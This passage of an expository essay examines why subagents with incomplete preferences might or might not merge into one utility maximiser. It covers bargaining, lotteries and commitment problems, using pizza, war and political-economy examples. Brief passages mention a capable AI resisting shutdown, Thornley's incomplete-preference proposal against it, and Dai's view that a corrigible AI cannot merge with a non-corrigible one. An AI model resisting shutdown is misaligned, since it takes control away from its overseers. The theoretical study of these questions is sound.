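# Commitment and enforcement problems that keep subagents from merging into one utility function

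## Subagents and the argument that they gain by merging

Decision theorists usually describe an agent by its utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected number. Many things that look like agents don't fit this description well. A person can want both to finish a thesis and to sleep without having a fixed trade-off between the two, and a company's goals may be whatever its department heads last agreed on. One way to describe such an agent is as a set of subagents, parts that each have consistent preferences and that together decide, by some rule, what the whole does.

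If each subagent can block changes it dislikes, the agent they make up will sometimes turn down two changes that together would have left every subagent better off. The subagents could avoid this waste by merging, a binding change after which they act as one agent maximising a single utility function. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that this prospect gives subagents a standing incentive to merge. But a merger is a contract that the subagents have to accept and that something has to enforce once one of them would rather leave. The argument for merging mainly concerns what the subagents would gain, and it mostly takes acceptance and enforcement for granted.

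### Committees with vetoes

The usual justification for utility functions is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The axiom relevant here, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, explains that an agent can choose between two options without meeting this requirement. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar. But someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may be just as torn when a dollar is added to the egg. That person has incomplete preferences, because they won't trade either item for the other but aren't indifferent between them.

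Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, pointed out that a committee can be consistent without having a utility function. Suppose two people share a pizza, and any change to it needs both votes. One cares only about having pepperoni, the other only about having mushrooms. If they have a mushroom pizza, they keep it, and likewise with pepperoni. Nobody can drain their money through a circular series of trades, because they never accept a change that either of them dislikes. They therefore pass the usual test of consistency, even though no utility function over toppings describes what they do.

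Wentworth also gave a construction in the other direction, from preferences to a committee. If an agent's preferences over finitely many options contain no cycles, the options can be plotted as points in a space with enough dimensions that B lies above A along every axis exactly when the agent prefers B to A. If each axis is treated as one committee member's utility, the agent behaves like a committee in which every member has a veto. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, gives a similar result for lotteries. Without completeness, but with the other standard axioms, a set of utility functions replaces the single one, and the agent prefers a lottery when every function in the set agrees.

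Wentworth cared most about the example of a financial market. Traders refuse deals that leave them worse off, so the deals the market as a whole will accept depend on which traders currently hold the wealth. Markets are about as hard to exploit as anything known, yet on this account they have no utility function.

### Soares's objection

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disagreed in a conversation with Wentworth that he later wrote up as a dialogue. They focused on two offers to a market with two traders, Alice and Bob. In the first, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first offer and Bob vetoes the second, so together they forgo a sure gain of 2 peppers. Wentworth took this as proof that an aggregate of agents is not itself an agent.

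Soares answered that competent traders would accept both offers, after which Alice would give Bob a pepper, leaving each with one more pepper than before. If the market rules did not allow such side payments, the traders would fight to make them possible. Sometimes the traders would not need side payments. Suppose Alice and Bob know that they will face one of two offers, with equal probability: a million dollars for Alice at a cost of one dollar to Bob, or the reverse. They can agree beforehand to accept whichever offer they get, which makes both far richer in expectation. Soares granted that the traders' utility functions alone do not determine how to share the gains, and that the traders also need some common idea of a fair split.

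Neither of them developed the point for more than a year. Then Thornley entered a contest with a proposal to use incomplete preferences to address the shutdown problem, the worry that a capable AI system would resist being switched off. (Thornley (2025) continues this work in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, which proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length.) If agents with gaps in their preferences tend to fill them, a safety scheme that relies on those gaps may fail. This concern led Wentworth, with Lorell, to work out Soares's objection properly, and *Why Not Subagents?* opens by conceding it.

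### The pizza contract

John and David must choose a pizza together. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least, and they disagree about what lies between.

| Utility to | Sausage | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

John and David start with some pizza and receive a few offers, say three, to swap their topping for a randomly chosen one. They accept an offer only if both prefer the new topping. So they will trade mushroom for pepperoni, but they won't trade mushroom for anchovy, because John vetoes it, or anchovy for pepperoni, because David does.

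A utility function can't represent these preferences by treating "no preference" as a tie. Mushroom would tie with anchovy, and anchovy with pepperoni, so mushroom would have to tie with pepperoni, but both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell call this pattern strong incompleteness. The agent prefers B (pepperoni) to A (mushroom) and has no preference between C (anchovy) and either of them.

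To fix this, John stops vetoing the move from mushroom to anchovy, and in exchange David stops vetoing the move from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now rank the options, from best to worst, as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, so they have a utility function. Whether both are better off depends on how often each kind of offer arrives.

Suppose David and John begin with mushroom or anchovy, at even odds, and receive at most one offer. If they have mushroom, they are offered anchovy one time in five. If they have anchovy, they are offered pepperoni four times in five. With both vetoes in place they never trade, and by the table David's expected utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. If both lift their vetoes, the probability of ending with mushroom falls from 50% to 40%, anchovy falls from 50% to 20%, and pepperoni rises from zero to 40%. John's expected utility rises to 2.2, but David's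 falls to 1.8, so David should not sign.

Wentworth and Lorell get round this by randomising. John lifts his veto for certain, and David lifts his with probability one quarter. Ten points still move into anchovy, but now only ten move out on average, so the chance of anchovy stays the same. The net effect is to move ten points from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer. David expects 2.1 and John 1.6. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off.

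Both John and David expect to gain from the contract before the draw, but afterward one of them will always want to cancel it. Three times in four, David keeps his veto and John gives his up, which leaves John with 1.4, less than he had without the contract. Otherwise, David is left with 1.8 and regrets signing.

The same argument applies to any strongly incomplete triple. The committee can add a preference for C over A with probability *p* and a preference for B over C with probability *q*. Raising *p* makes C more frequent and raising *q* makes it less frequent, so by continuity some pair of values, not both zero, leaves the frequency of C unchanged. The net effect is to shift probability from A to B, and every member of the committee prefers B to A.

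If the preferences contain no such triple, the agent already has a utility function. Its options can be sorted into groups so that it has no preference between options in the same group. Because the preferences are not strongly incomplete, if the agent prefers one option in a group to one option in another, it prefers everything in the first group to everything in the second. Numbering the groups from worst to best therefore gives each option a utility. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because agents that have them can do better by their own subagents' standards, and that only a utility maximiser's preferences are free of this pressure.

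They offered this as a sketch and list its weaknesses themselves. If David and John disagree about how likely the various offers are, there may be no value of *q* that both find attractive. In the original setup, the two also never trade down in the hope of trading up later, which is odd because they sign a contract purely for the sake of later trades. Thornley rejects the conclusion outright, since an agent that plans ahead can follow rules that avoid the loss and leave its preferences incomplete. The more modest claim survives these objections fairly well. Subagents that can only veto trades one at a time miss gains that a binding agreement could secure.

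### What a merged agent maximises

An arrangement is Pareto-optimal if no alternative is a Pareto improvement on it. The set of such arrangements is the Pareto frontier, and subagents that negotiate well should end up on it. Whichever point on it they reach, the merged agent maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

The reason is geometric. Each policy the merged agent could follow is a point on a graph, with David's expected utility on one axis and John's on the other. Because the agent can also toss a coin between policies, the points fill a convex shape, meaning one without dents. Through any point on the outer edge of such a shape there is a straight line that leaves the whole shape on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weights. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) prove a version of this for an agent that makes a sequence of decisions on behalf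 of several principals. Their principals are people, companies or states, so applying the result to parts of one agent is an analogy, but a close one, because the proof needs only utility functions, a common set of policies and the ability to randomise. The analogy could still fail for parts whose preferences are too unsteady to count as utility functions.

For the pizza committee the weights are easy to compute. Give David weight *w* and John 1 − *w*. Pepperoni then scores 3 − *w*, anchovy 1 + 2*w* and mushroom 2 − *w*. If *w* is below one third the merged agent has John's own ranking, and if it is above two thirds it has David's. In between it ranks pepperoni first, then anchovy, then mushroom, which is the order the two get by lifting both vetoes. At exactly two thirds pepperoni and anchovy tie. The randomised contract sits on that tie: it maximises the weighted sum with two thirds on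 David, and the draw decides what to do where the sum is indifferent. (The weights mean nothing apart from the scales. Double all of David's numbers, halve his weight relative to John's, and the merged agent behaves just as before.)

John Harsanyi reached weighted sums by a different argument in 1955, and the result is usually named after him. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an informal exposition written with AI in mind, assumes that every individual and the aggregate satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It also assumes that the aggregate prefers one option to another whenever all the individuals do, and that there is at least one pair of options on which all the individuals agree. It follows that the aggregate must maximise some weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Harsanyi used a slightly different condition, that the aggregate is indifferent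 whenever every individual is. Neither version determines the weights, which are most of what a subagent would care about when deciding whether to merge.

A commenter on that exposition described two agents, one that wants at least nine tenths of the universe made into paperclips and one that wants the same share made into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. Giving everything to one side for certain leaves the other worse off than fighting, but an even lottery gives each a 50% chance, which both prefer to fighting. However, no expected-utility maximiser strictly prefers a lottery to both of its prizes, so a merged agent cannot want the lottery for its own sake. A solution proposed in the same discussion is to toss a coin first and then build the agent that the coin selects. The pizza contract works in a similar way when its random numbers are drawn at the signing.

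Fixed weights also require shared beliefs. In an example by Critch and Russell, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake, and each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. An even split gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly, each expects 27. No robot that sees the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of their expected utilities can follow this policy. The pair should want an agent whose weights shift over time towards whoever predicts better. Subagents that disagree about the world therefore have reason to merge, but not into a single fixed utility function.

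### Descriptions and real parts

So far "subagent" has meant both a member of a committee that describes an agent's behaviour and an actual part of the agent that could sign a contract. Wentworth's construction concerns behaviour. It shows that for any preferences without cycles, there is a committee that would choose the same way. An agent can fit that description without containing a committee. It may have gaps in its preferences because it lacks information, or because working out every comparison would take too much effort. Even if committees gain by signing contracts, it does not follow that an agent that chooses as a committee would will sign any, since it may contain no subagents that could do so.

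Wentworth made a related point against Soares, saying that no argument about forgone gains will persuade the pancreas and the thalamus to start trading energy with each other. Soares agreed that many existing systems are poor at taking certain gains, but said his claim was about parts clever enough to notice the gains and motivated enough to pursue them. The same restriction applies to ratification and enforcement, because only a part that represents its own prospects and acts on them can refuse terms, hold out for better ones, or break a promise. Where the subagents are only a way of describing the whole, something else, perhaps a designer or a training process, would have to fill the gaps, and it would not need anyone's consent.

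Recent descriptive work on neural networks includes Lee, Kondor and Ngo's *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which models a subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes and measures its welfare by the logarithm of the probability it assigns to what happens. The paper combines subagents by again taking a weighted sum, this time of their log-probabilities, and then asks whether each member expects more welfare under the combined distribution than under its own. With only two possible outcomes, no combination of two subagents with different distributions benefits one without harming the other. With three or more outcomes, combinations exist in which every member strictly gains, although for some sets of subagents no choice of positive weights achieves this. Whether a trained network contains parts that could recognize a beneficial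 merger and bargain over it is a separate empirical question.

Markets are the clearest example of subagents that really are separate agents, and they do not obviously support the optimistic view that subagents will merge. Traders can sign contracts and have good reason to want the gains. Yet Wentworth and Lorell observe that most economists deny that real markets behave like a single utility maximiser. They take this as a sign that someone may be able to make money by arranging the missing contracts and charging for the service. It is at least as plausible that many of these contracts are missing because they are hard to agree on or enforce.

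Their own argument allows for that. They say that if the parties can write any contract they like, only a bargaining problem remains, and only "some kind of bargaining breakdown" can leave the system worse off than it could have been. The example with a single offer shows how broad this exception is. Once John has agreed to lift his veto for certain, neither man loses by the contract as long as the chance that David lifts his is between one in eight and one in two. At one in eight, David gets the whole gain, rising from 2 to 2.15 while John stays at 1.5. At one in two, John rises to 1.8 and David stays at 2. Every contract in that range is Pareto-optimal, so efficiency gives them no reason to choose one over another. If each holds out for the end of the range that favors him, they sign nothing, and the committee keeps turning down trades that would have helped them both.

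## What the merger contract requires, step by step

Someone has to propose the merger's terms, and the parties have to ratify them. They may then have to draw random numbers, and after that each has to comply when its turn comes. A different problem can arise at each step, so holding out for better terms is only one of the ways a merger can fail. Parties who expect trouble at the last step may never sign.

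A simpler pizza contract shows the steps more clearly. Each round starts afresh. Half the time John and David hold mushroom and are offered anchovy, and half the time they hold anchovy and are offered pepperoni. As before, John values mushroom at 2, anchovy at 1 and pepperoni at 3, while David values them at 1, 3 and 2. If both keep their vetoes, they never trade, so John averages 1.5 and David 2. If both lift their vetoes, they accept every trade, and their averages rise to 2 and 2.5. John loses 1 when they trade for anchovy and David loses 1 when they trade for pepperoni, but each gains 2 from the trade in which the other loses.

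### Proposing terms

John and David need to know little about each other's tastes to write this contract. Lifting both vetoes replaces mushroom with pepperoni and leaves the frequency of anchovy unchanged, so anyone who prefers pepperoni to mushroom gains, however strongly he feels about anchovy.

John and David do need to know how often each offer arrives. If they hold mushroom in a fraction *m* of rounds, lifting both vetoes is worth 2 − 3*m* per round to John and 3*m* − 1 to David. Both gain only if *m* is between one third and two thirds.

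John and David's beliefs about *m* can therefore stop the deal, whatever its true value. Suppose John thinks *m* is 0.7 and David thinks it is 0.3. Each expects to make most of the sacrifices and values the contract at −0.1, so neither signs. Randomising does not help, because any pair of probabilities that looks worthwhile to John looks bad to David. *Why Not Subagents?* suggests that bets or insurance might solve such cases, and an even bet would work here. David pays John half a unit whenever they hold mushroom, and John pays David half a unit whenever they hold anchovy. Each expects to win 0.2 a round, which more than covers the 0.1 loss. But they need a form of payment that both value, and the loser of each bet has to pay.

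The strength of their preferences starts to matter when John and David argue over how to share the gain. In the earlier randomised contract, John wants the highest probability of David lifting his veto that David will accept, which is one half with the utilities in the table. If pepperoni were worth only 1.4 to David, he would accept at most five sixteenths.

Suppose John gets to make one final offer and thinks there is a 60% chance that David is the more flexible type. If he asks for one half, he gains 0.3 if David accepts, or 0.18 on average. If he asks for five sixteenths, he gains 0.15 for certain. So he asks for one half, and by his own estimate there is a 40% chance that David refuses, even though milder terms would have helped them both. David could tell John how much he likes pepperoni, but he would have reason to say 1.4 even if it were false.

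States face the same choice when they bargain under the threat of war. According to Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), a state that offers more is more likely to avoid a war but keeps less if the other side accepts, and the best offer usually carries some risk of rejection. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* made a more general objection by citing the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which applies when a buyer and a seller keep their valuations private and neither can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. No voluntary procedure can then guarantee that they trade exactly when there is something to gain, unless an outsider subsidises it. The commenter thought that smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, might get round this by disclosing private information only under agreed conditions, but expected them to be expensive to write.

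The pizza committee has an easier problem than the theorem's buyer and seller, because John and David know each other's rankings. A contract in which David lifts his veto one time in four helps both of them, whichever type David is. David would be certain to accept that contract, but John would gain only 0.1 from it, so he prefers to gamble on the tougher demand.

A contract meant to last also has to deal with changing circumstances. If vegetarians are likely to come by and offer sausage for mushroom, then mushroom is worth having to trade, but it loses that value as time runs out or as John and David learn that there are fewer vegetarians than they thought. Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest that the parties may have to commit to a policy for what to do as time passes and they learn more, rather than to one fixed ranking of toppings. Such a policy is much harder to write down. Another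 commenter asked whether subagents might also have preferences about the dealmaking itself. A subagent that dislikes the effort of negotiating, or dislikes having its affairs settled by lottery, may prefer to leave the gaps in the agent's preferences unfilled.

Some pairs of agents may have no merger terms that both can accept. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Wei Dai predicted that AI systems will coordinate much more easily than people do, for example by combining their utility functions and merging. But Dai thought that a corrigible AI, one that lets a human shut it down or change how it works, seemingly could not merge with an AI that is not corrigible or is corrigible in a different way. The two might agree on how to weigh every other outcome but have no compromise on who can shut down the merged system.

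### Ratifying them

If each member of a committee can block any change, a merger needs every member's consent. This protects each member from a merger that would leave it worse off, but it also lets each member hold out for a larger share. Suppose three subagents each get 2, and a merger would give them 9 to divide. Any one of them could demand 5, because that would still leave the other two with 2 each. If all three demand 5, the demands total 15 and there is no deal. The problem grows with the number of subagents. If ten subagents each get 2 and a merger would produce 30, each could demand 12, and the demands would total four times what there is to share.

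Under majority rule, no subagent can hold out alone, because the others can go ahead without it. But two of the three subagents could then ratify a merger that gave them 4.5 each and the third nothing. A subagent with zero weight in the merged utility function couldn't look for new allies before the next vote, as a losing legislator can, because there are no more votes after the merger. Any subagent that might end up in the minority therefore has good reason to oppose majority rule before anyone proposes terms. The three could compromise by letting a majority decide as long as nobody gets less than 2, but then somebody has to enforce that minimum against the majority.

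Sometimes no terms would pass a unanimous vote. In the model of Lee and colleagues, one way to combine subagents is to take a weighted average of their probability distributions, which amounts to picking one member at random and letting it decide everything. Lee and colleagues prove that no such average can make one member better off without making another worse off.

A member's gain from joining equals the entropy of its own distribution (a measure of how spread out the distribution is), minus the entropy of the combined distribution, minus a term for how far the combined distribution departs from the member's own. That last term is never negative. The combined distribution is a weighted average of the members' distributions, so its entropy is at least the weighted average of theirs. The weighted average of the members' gains therefore cannot exceed zero.

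This standard is very demanding, however, because each member compares the merger with having the whole agent to itself. John and David instead compare their contract with a stalemate. Subagents whose alternative is a damaging struggle might all vote for a lottery that the model rules out.

### Voting before anyone knows who will gain

So far the voters have known how they would fare. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) showed that when voters don't know this, a majority can reject a reform that would benefit a majority, even if every voter is rational, looks ahead and is indifferent to risk.

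In their example, scaled to 100 voters, 40 work in a sector that will certainly gain from a reform. Of the other 60, 20 will gain and 40 will lose, which makes 60 winners in all. Each winner gains 0.2 and each loser loses 0.2, so the total rises by 4. If all the voters knew whether they would gain or lose, the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40. But suppose the 60 know only that one in three of them will gain. Each then expects to lose about 0.067, so all 60 vote no and the reform fails by 60 votes to 40.

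In Fernandez and Rodrik's model of trade reform, this ignorance is about the cost of changing sectors. When a country lowers its tariffs, some workers would do better to change, but they have to pay for training before they learn how costly the change will be for them. The model was meant to explain why business opposed trade reforms that it later defended. Authoritarian governments imposed such reforms in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, in Chile in the 1970s and in Turkey in the 1980s, and once the reforms were in place, business became their staunchest defender.

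The same ignorance can also lead voters to accept a reform that most of them will regret. In a second example, 90 of the 100 voters don't know whether they will gain or lose. Of these, 20 will gain 0.3 each and 70 will lose 0.067 each, so each expects to gain about 0.015 on average and votes yes. Once the 70 learn that they have lost, they can repeal the reform if there is a second vote. Voters who reject a reform never learn how they would have done, so they go on rejecting it. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that such votes favour the status quo. Voters who foresee a repeal may also reject a reform that they would have accepted as permanent, because retraining isn't worthwhile for a change that won't last.

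This applies to subagents only by analogy, and the fit is partial. Subagents might well be uncertain who would gain from a merger, for instance if the merged agent's priorities depend on opportunities that nobody can foresee. But a binding merger can't be repealed, and without repeal the bias towards the status quo largely disappears. Subagents that vote by majority could then accept a bad merger as easily as they could refuse a good one.

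The argument also depends on votes counting equally, however strongly each voter feels. Fernandez and Rodrik say that if voters had a costless way to make the strength of their preferences count, every reform that raised total welfare would pass. A few subagents that deal with each other constantly might come closer to this than a national electorate does. When ratification must be unanimous, uncertainty about who will lose can help the parties agree. David and John can both sign a randomised contract only because neither knows yet who will lose the draw, and the loser would veto it if he knew.

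Winners could also persuade doubtful voters by promising to compensate the losers. Fernandez and Rodrik point out that the majority may break this promise once its members know they have won. In a published comment, also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004), Antonio Ciccone argued more hopefully that a reform gives people a reason to move into the activities that benefit from it, and that those who move will then vote to keep it, even if they would have voted against it had they known their fate from the start. Subagents have less room to adapt this way. A subagent that wants anchovy can't easily become one that wants mushroom, since its preferences are what distinguish it from the others.

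### Drawing the random numbers

The two-trade deal needs no lottery, because the two kinds of offer are equally common. The earlier contract needs a lottery that David can't run in private, because he could always claim that the coins let him keep his veto. That would leave John worse off than if he had never signed.

This step is probably the easiest to get right. Each man can write down a whole number from 0 to 3. They then reveal both numbers at once, add them and divide by 4, and David lifts his veto if the remainder is 0. As long as one of them picks his number at random, all four remainders are equally likely, whatever the other does. They must reveal the numbers together, because a man who saw the other's number first could choose his own to get the remainder he wanted. They must also sign before they draw, and neither may withdraw in between, since otherwise the loser could escape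 the result by objecting to the wording.

### Complying

Suppose John and David have both signed the two-trade deal. The round begins with them holding mushroom, and someone offers anchovy. John gets 1 if he allows the trade as agreed and 2 if he vetoes it. David can't compensate him, because a round that starts with mushroom contains no pepperoni offer, so John vetoes. If the round had begun with anchovy, David would have vetoed for the same reason.

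The table gives each man's average payoff for a single round, depending on what each of them does when his turn comes.

| | David lifts his veto | David keeps his veto |
|---|---|---|
| John lifts his veto | John 2, David 2.5 | John 1, David 3 |
| John keeps his veto | John 2.5, David 1.5 | John 1.5, David 2 |

John and David each do better by half a point if they keep their veto, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by defecting although both would prefer that neither did. Signing the contract doesn't change this unless something deters them from breaking it, such as an outside penalty or the prospect of many more rounds.

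An immediate side payment, the kind Soares had in mind, would also solve the problem. John loses 1 from anchovy and David gains 2, so David could give John something worth 1.5 when John accepts, and neither would have to trust the other. John and David need a contract because they have only pizza to trade, and David has to do his part in a different situation, which may not arise in that round.

Randomised terms make compliance harder. In the two-trade deal, both men want the contract to stand until the offer arrives, because each might still benefit from the other's promise. If they draw lots at the signing instead, the loser (John, if David gets to keep his veto) immediately has nothing left to gain from keeping his word.

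Richard Ngo, one of Lee's co-authors, makes this point with two agents who each want as much cake as possible. If they merge into an agent that gives one of them more weight, that one gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent doesn't care who gets the cake, and a tiny incentive could lead it to give one agent's entire share to the other. They could toss a coin for the larger weight, but the loser would gain nothing by keeping the agreement and would have a strong incentive to break it.

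A finished merger would not have this problem, because once the merged agent controls everything, the loser no longer exists as a separate party that could break its word. Dai relied on this in arguing that AI systems able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. The danger lies between the coin toss and the point when the loser gives up its power to act. Even if the parties toss the coin first and then build the agent it selects, the loser has to help build it, or at least not interfere.

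### Fighting over what cannot be divided

When the parties want something that only one of them can have, a lottery may be the only peaceful way to share it. Some political scientists have treated indivisible goods, such as holy places, as a cause of war in their own right, because if the good cannot be split and neither side will settle for nothing, there seems to be no agreement that both prefer to fighting.

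Powell showed that such an agreement always exists. Suppose two states want the same territory, which is worth 1. If they fight, the first wins with probability *p*, otherwise the second wins, and the war destroys a fraction *d* of the territory's value. Fighting therefore gives them *p*(1 − *d*) and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) on average. If they instead award the territory by lottery with the same odds, they get *p* and 1 − *p* on average. With *p* at 0.6 and *d* at 0.2, war gives the first state 0.48 and the second 0.32 on average, while the lottery gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Even states that enjoy taking risks should prefer the lottery, because it offers the same gamble without the destruction.

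On Powell's account, then, the parties fight because they cannot commit themselves to accept the result. He compares the lottery to binding arbitration, which saves both sides the cost of a lawsuit but has little to offer if the loser can still go to court. (In his wider theory, a shift in power can make promises unreliable even when the good is easy to divide.)

His argument is about states, but very little of it is specific to them. It assumes that conflict causes some loss and that the two parties agree about the odds. Parts of an agent might "fight" by blocking each other's plans or wasting shared effort. The analogy fails if a part that loses the lottery cannot keep fighting, because then the lottery works and there is no commitment problem.

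Dai gave a numerical example in reply to someone who thought that wars happen only when at least one side doesn't know who would win. Suppose everyone knows that country A has a 90% chance of conquering country B, and that war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead and each save the $1 trillion. But if nothing enforces the result, A will go to war anyway when it loses the roll, which raises B's probability of being conquered from 90% to 99%.

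The 99% figure depends on B surrendering peacefully if it loses the roll, which it might not do. Fighting would give B a 10% chance of staying independent at a cost of $1 trillion, which is worth it if B values independence at more than $10 trillion. In that case neither side abides by the roll, and they fight the same war they would have fought without it.

Dai also considered letting A take over for certain and pay B for giving up its 10% chance. But after the takeover, A could seize all of B's property, including the payment. A subagent that accepted a small weight in exchange for a promised benefit would face the same risk if another subagent controlled the benefit afterwards. The subagent would be safer if the promise were part of the merged agent's utility function, provided it could check that the merged agent really had that function.

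### One seat in the boat

A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* argued that the case for merging fails when some changes are irreversible, as death is. Another reader answered that a trade that requires raising the dead has probability zero, so a committee loses nothing by failing to agree on it. The commenter then gave an example that might really arise. John and David are slowly dying on a desert island, and a rescue boat with room for only one of them may come. If neither cares about the other, neither will agree to be left behind, so they would sign no contract. The commenter expected bargaining to break down and one of them to kill the other.

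The other reader replied that this pair do not have the strongly incomplete preferences that the original argument needs, only two goals that exclude each other. That is true, so under the argument for merging they gain nothing from trading vetoes. If the only possible outcomes are that John is saved or that David is, whatever helps one harms the other, much as in the two-outcome case of Lee and colleagues. But a fight adds another possible outcome, in which both die, so by Powell's reasoning there is something to gain from an agreement.

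Suppose that if the two men fight, each has a 40% chance of getting the seat alive, and there is a 20% chance that both die. If they draw lots, each has a 50% chance, so both should prefer to draw. But the loser of the draw will die if he stays on the beach and has a 40% chance of living if he fights, so he will fight. The other man can foresee this, so the draw is no better for either of them than fighting. Punishment won't make the loser keep his word either, because it is hard to threaten him with anything worse than the death he agreed to accept.

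Another reader thought the parties could overcome the difficulty by trading promises in advance about who will die. John and David would probably find it easier to agree before the voyage, when a shipwreck was unlikely and each had more to lose from a quarrel. But the loser will still want the seat when the boat arrives, and he will try to take it unless someone or something can keep him on the beach.

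## Why a subagent that would lose bargaining power refuses

The loser of a draw for the boat has nothing left to gain from keeping his word. A merger can also fail by leaving one party unable to make the others keep theirs. Suppose John has to go first in the two-trade deal and give up his veto for good. He gains half a point a round if David follows, and loses half a point if David doesn't. David does better by keeping his veto, and John can no longer block anything in response. John should therefore sign only if he thinks David is more likely than not to follow.

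A party's bargaining power, its ability to obtain good terms, depends largely on its outside option, the payoff it can secure without a deal. John's veto blocks good trades, but it is also his outside option and the only reason David has to care what John wants. A merger that removed the veto would allow those trades, but it would also leave David with no reason to care what John wants.

### Handing over sole control

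Ngo illustrates the problem with a marriage. If each spouse makes some of the decisions and they can't always confer, some of their choices will clash. One might book a holiday for the week the other has arranged for builders to come. They could avoid every clash by letting one spouse decide everything while taking full account of what the other wants. That arrangement is on the Pareto frontier, but Ngo would refuse it in any realistic case, because a spouse with sole control has no incentive to keep considering the other's wishes. So both spouses keep some power and put up with some clashes. Ngo thinks countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition for much the same reason.

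Ngo was answering a reader who had argued that two merging agents should always end up on the Pareto frontier. They disagreed because they assumed different things about what the agents can build. If the agents can write a new agent and put both utility functions into it, neither has to rule the other. Ngo had in mind agents that can only combine themselves, by settling which of them decides what, and then a fully consistent whole often means that one of them is in charge. The parts of a human mind are probably closer to Ngo's case, because a person has no separate, neutral decision-maker to appoint.

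The marriage analogy understates the problem in one respect. Spouses usually care about each other, so a husband with sole control might treat his wife well out of affection, but a subagent that cares only about pepperoni has no such motive.

People who can't rely on promises about how they will be treated may decide not to marry at all. In *Marriage Market Equilibrium and Bargaining in Marriage*, Lundberg and Pollak note that the standard economic model of marriage predicts that there cannot be both unmarried men and unmarried women. Yet many men and women stayed single under what demographers call the European marriage pattern. Lundberg and Pollak suggest that this may be because prospective spouses can't make binding agreements about how they will share things once married. The pattern is weak evidence for this explanation, since staying single has other possible causes, such as the cost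 of setting up a household. But it does show that such a refusal would look from outside like a match that didn't happen, with no open quarrel.

### The ruler and the citizens

The economist Ronald Coase is known for the idea that people with clear property rights and no obstacles to contracting will bargain to an efficient outcome, whoever starts with the rights. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, Acemoglu (2002) asks why this reasoning fails for political power. If a ruler's policies make a country poor, the citizens could pay the ruler to adopt better ones and still be better off.

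In Acemoglu's model, the citizens first decide how hard to work and whether to produce for the market or by an inferior method that the ruler can't tax. The ruler then sets the tax and can take everything that reaches the market. With one choice of numbers, if the citizens avoid the market, they get 0.2 a year and the ruler gets 0.1 from natural resources. If they produce for the market, there is 0.6 a year to share after allowing for their effort, twice the previous total. Splitting the gain evenly would give the ruler 0.25 and the citizens 0.35.

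The ruler can't bring this about by promising a tax of 0.25. By the time the tax is due, the citizens have already put in effort that lowered their payoff by 0.5, and the ruler can take 1.1, including the natural resources. The ruler does best by taking all of it. The citizens foresee this and avoid the market.

The ruler could instead step down in return for a pension of 0.25 a year. But the citizens would then do best to stop paying, which would leave them with 0.6 and the former ruler with nothing. Since staying in power is worth 0.1 a year, the ruler stays.

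Acemoglu calls this a double commitment problem. Those who keep power can't commit to restraining themselves, and those who give it up can't be sure of being paid. He proves that they reach the full 0.6 if either the ruler can commit to a tax or the citizens can commit to a pension. Their bargaining strength then affects only how they divide it. If neither can commit, and nobody's behaviour depends on the past, they get only 0.3. Repeated dealings can provide some discipline, but a ruler who has stepped down has little power to punish citizens who stop paying.

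A large gain doesn't by itself overcome the problem. In the figures Acemoglu cites, income per head was $12,152 in South Korea and $1,183 in North Korea. Closing even part of that gap would produce more than enough to make the North's leaders rich. Acemoglu grants that sincere belief in their economic system might explain why they first chose it, but he argues that by the 1980s or 1990s it had plainly failed and they kept it because it served their own interests. His model may explain why the population couldn't pay them to give it up.

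A subagent with a veto is in a position similar to the ruler's. If it keeps control of the merged agent, the others can't trust its restraint, and if it gives up control, it can't count on its share. But Acemoglu's ruler and citizens lack an enforcer because the state normally enforces contracts and no higher authority can hold the state to its own. Subagents may well have a higher authority, such as the designer of the system they belong to. The citizens also remain a separate party who could break their promise after the ruler steps down, whereas a completed merger leaves no separate party to do so.

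### How large a shift in power is too large

A subagent can tolerate some loss of bargaining power if the gains are big enough. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* gives a condition under which the loss is too large. In its model, two parties divide a pie worth 1 in every period, and neither can commit to how they will divide later pies. One unit received next period is worth δ today, where δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The whole stream of pies is therefore worth B = 1/(1 − δ) today.

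Either party can fight instead of bargaining. As in Powell's territorial dispute, *p* is a party's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction that fighting destroys. Here the winner takes the whole stream of pies, so a fight is worth *p*(1 − *d*)B to that party. M1(t) and M2(t) are the amounts that party 1 and party 2 can secure by fighting at time t.

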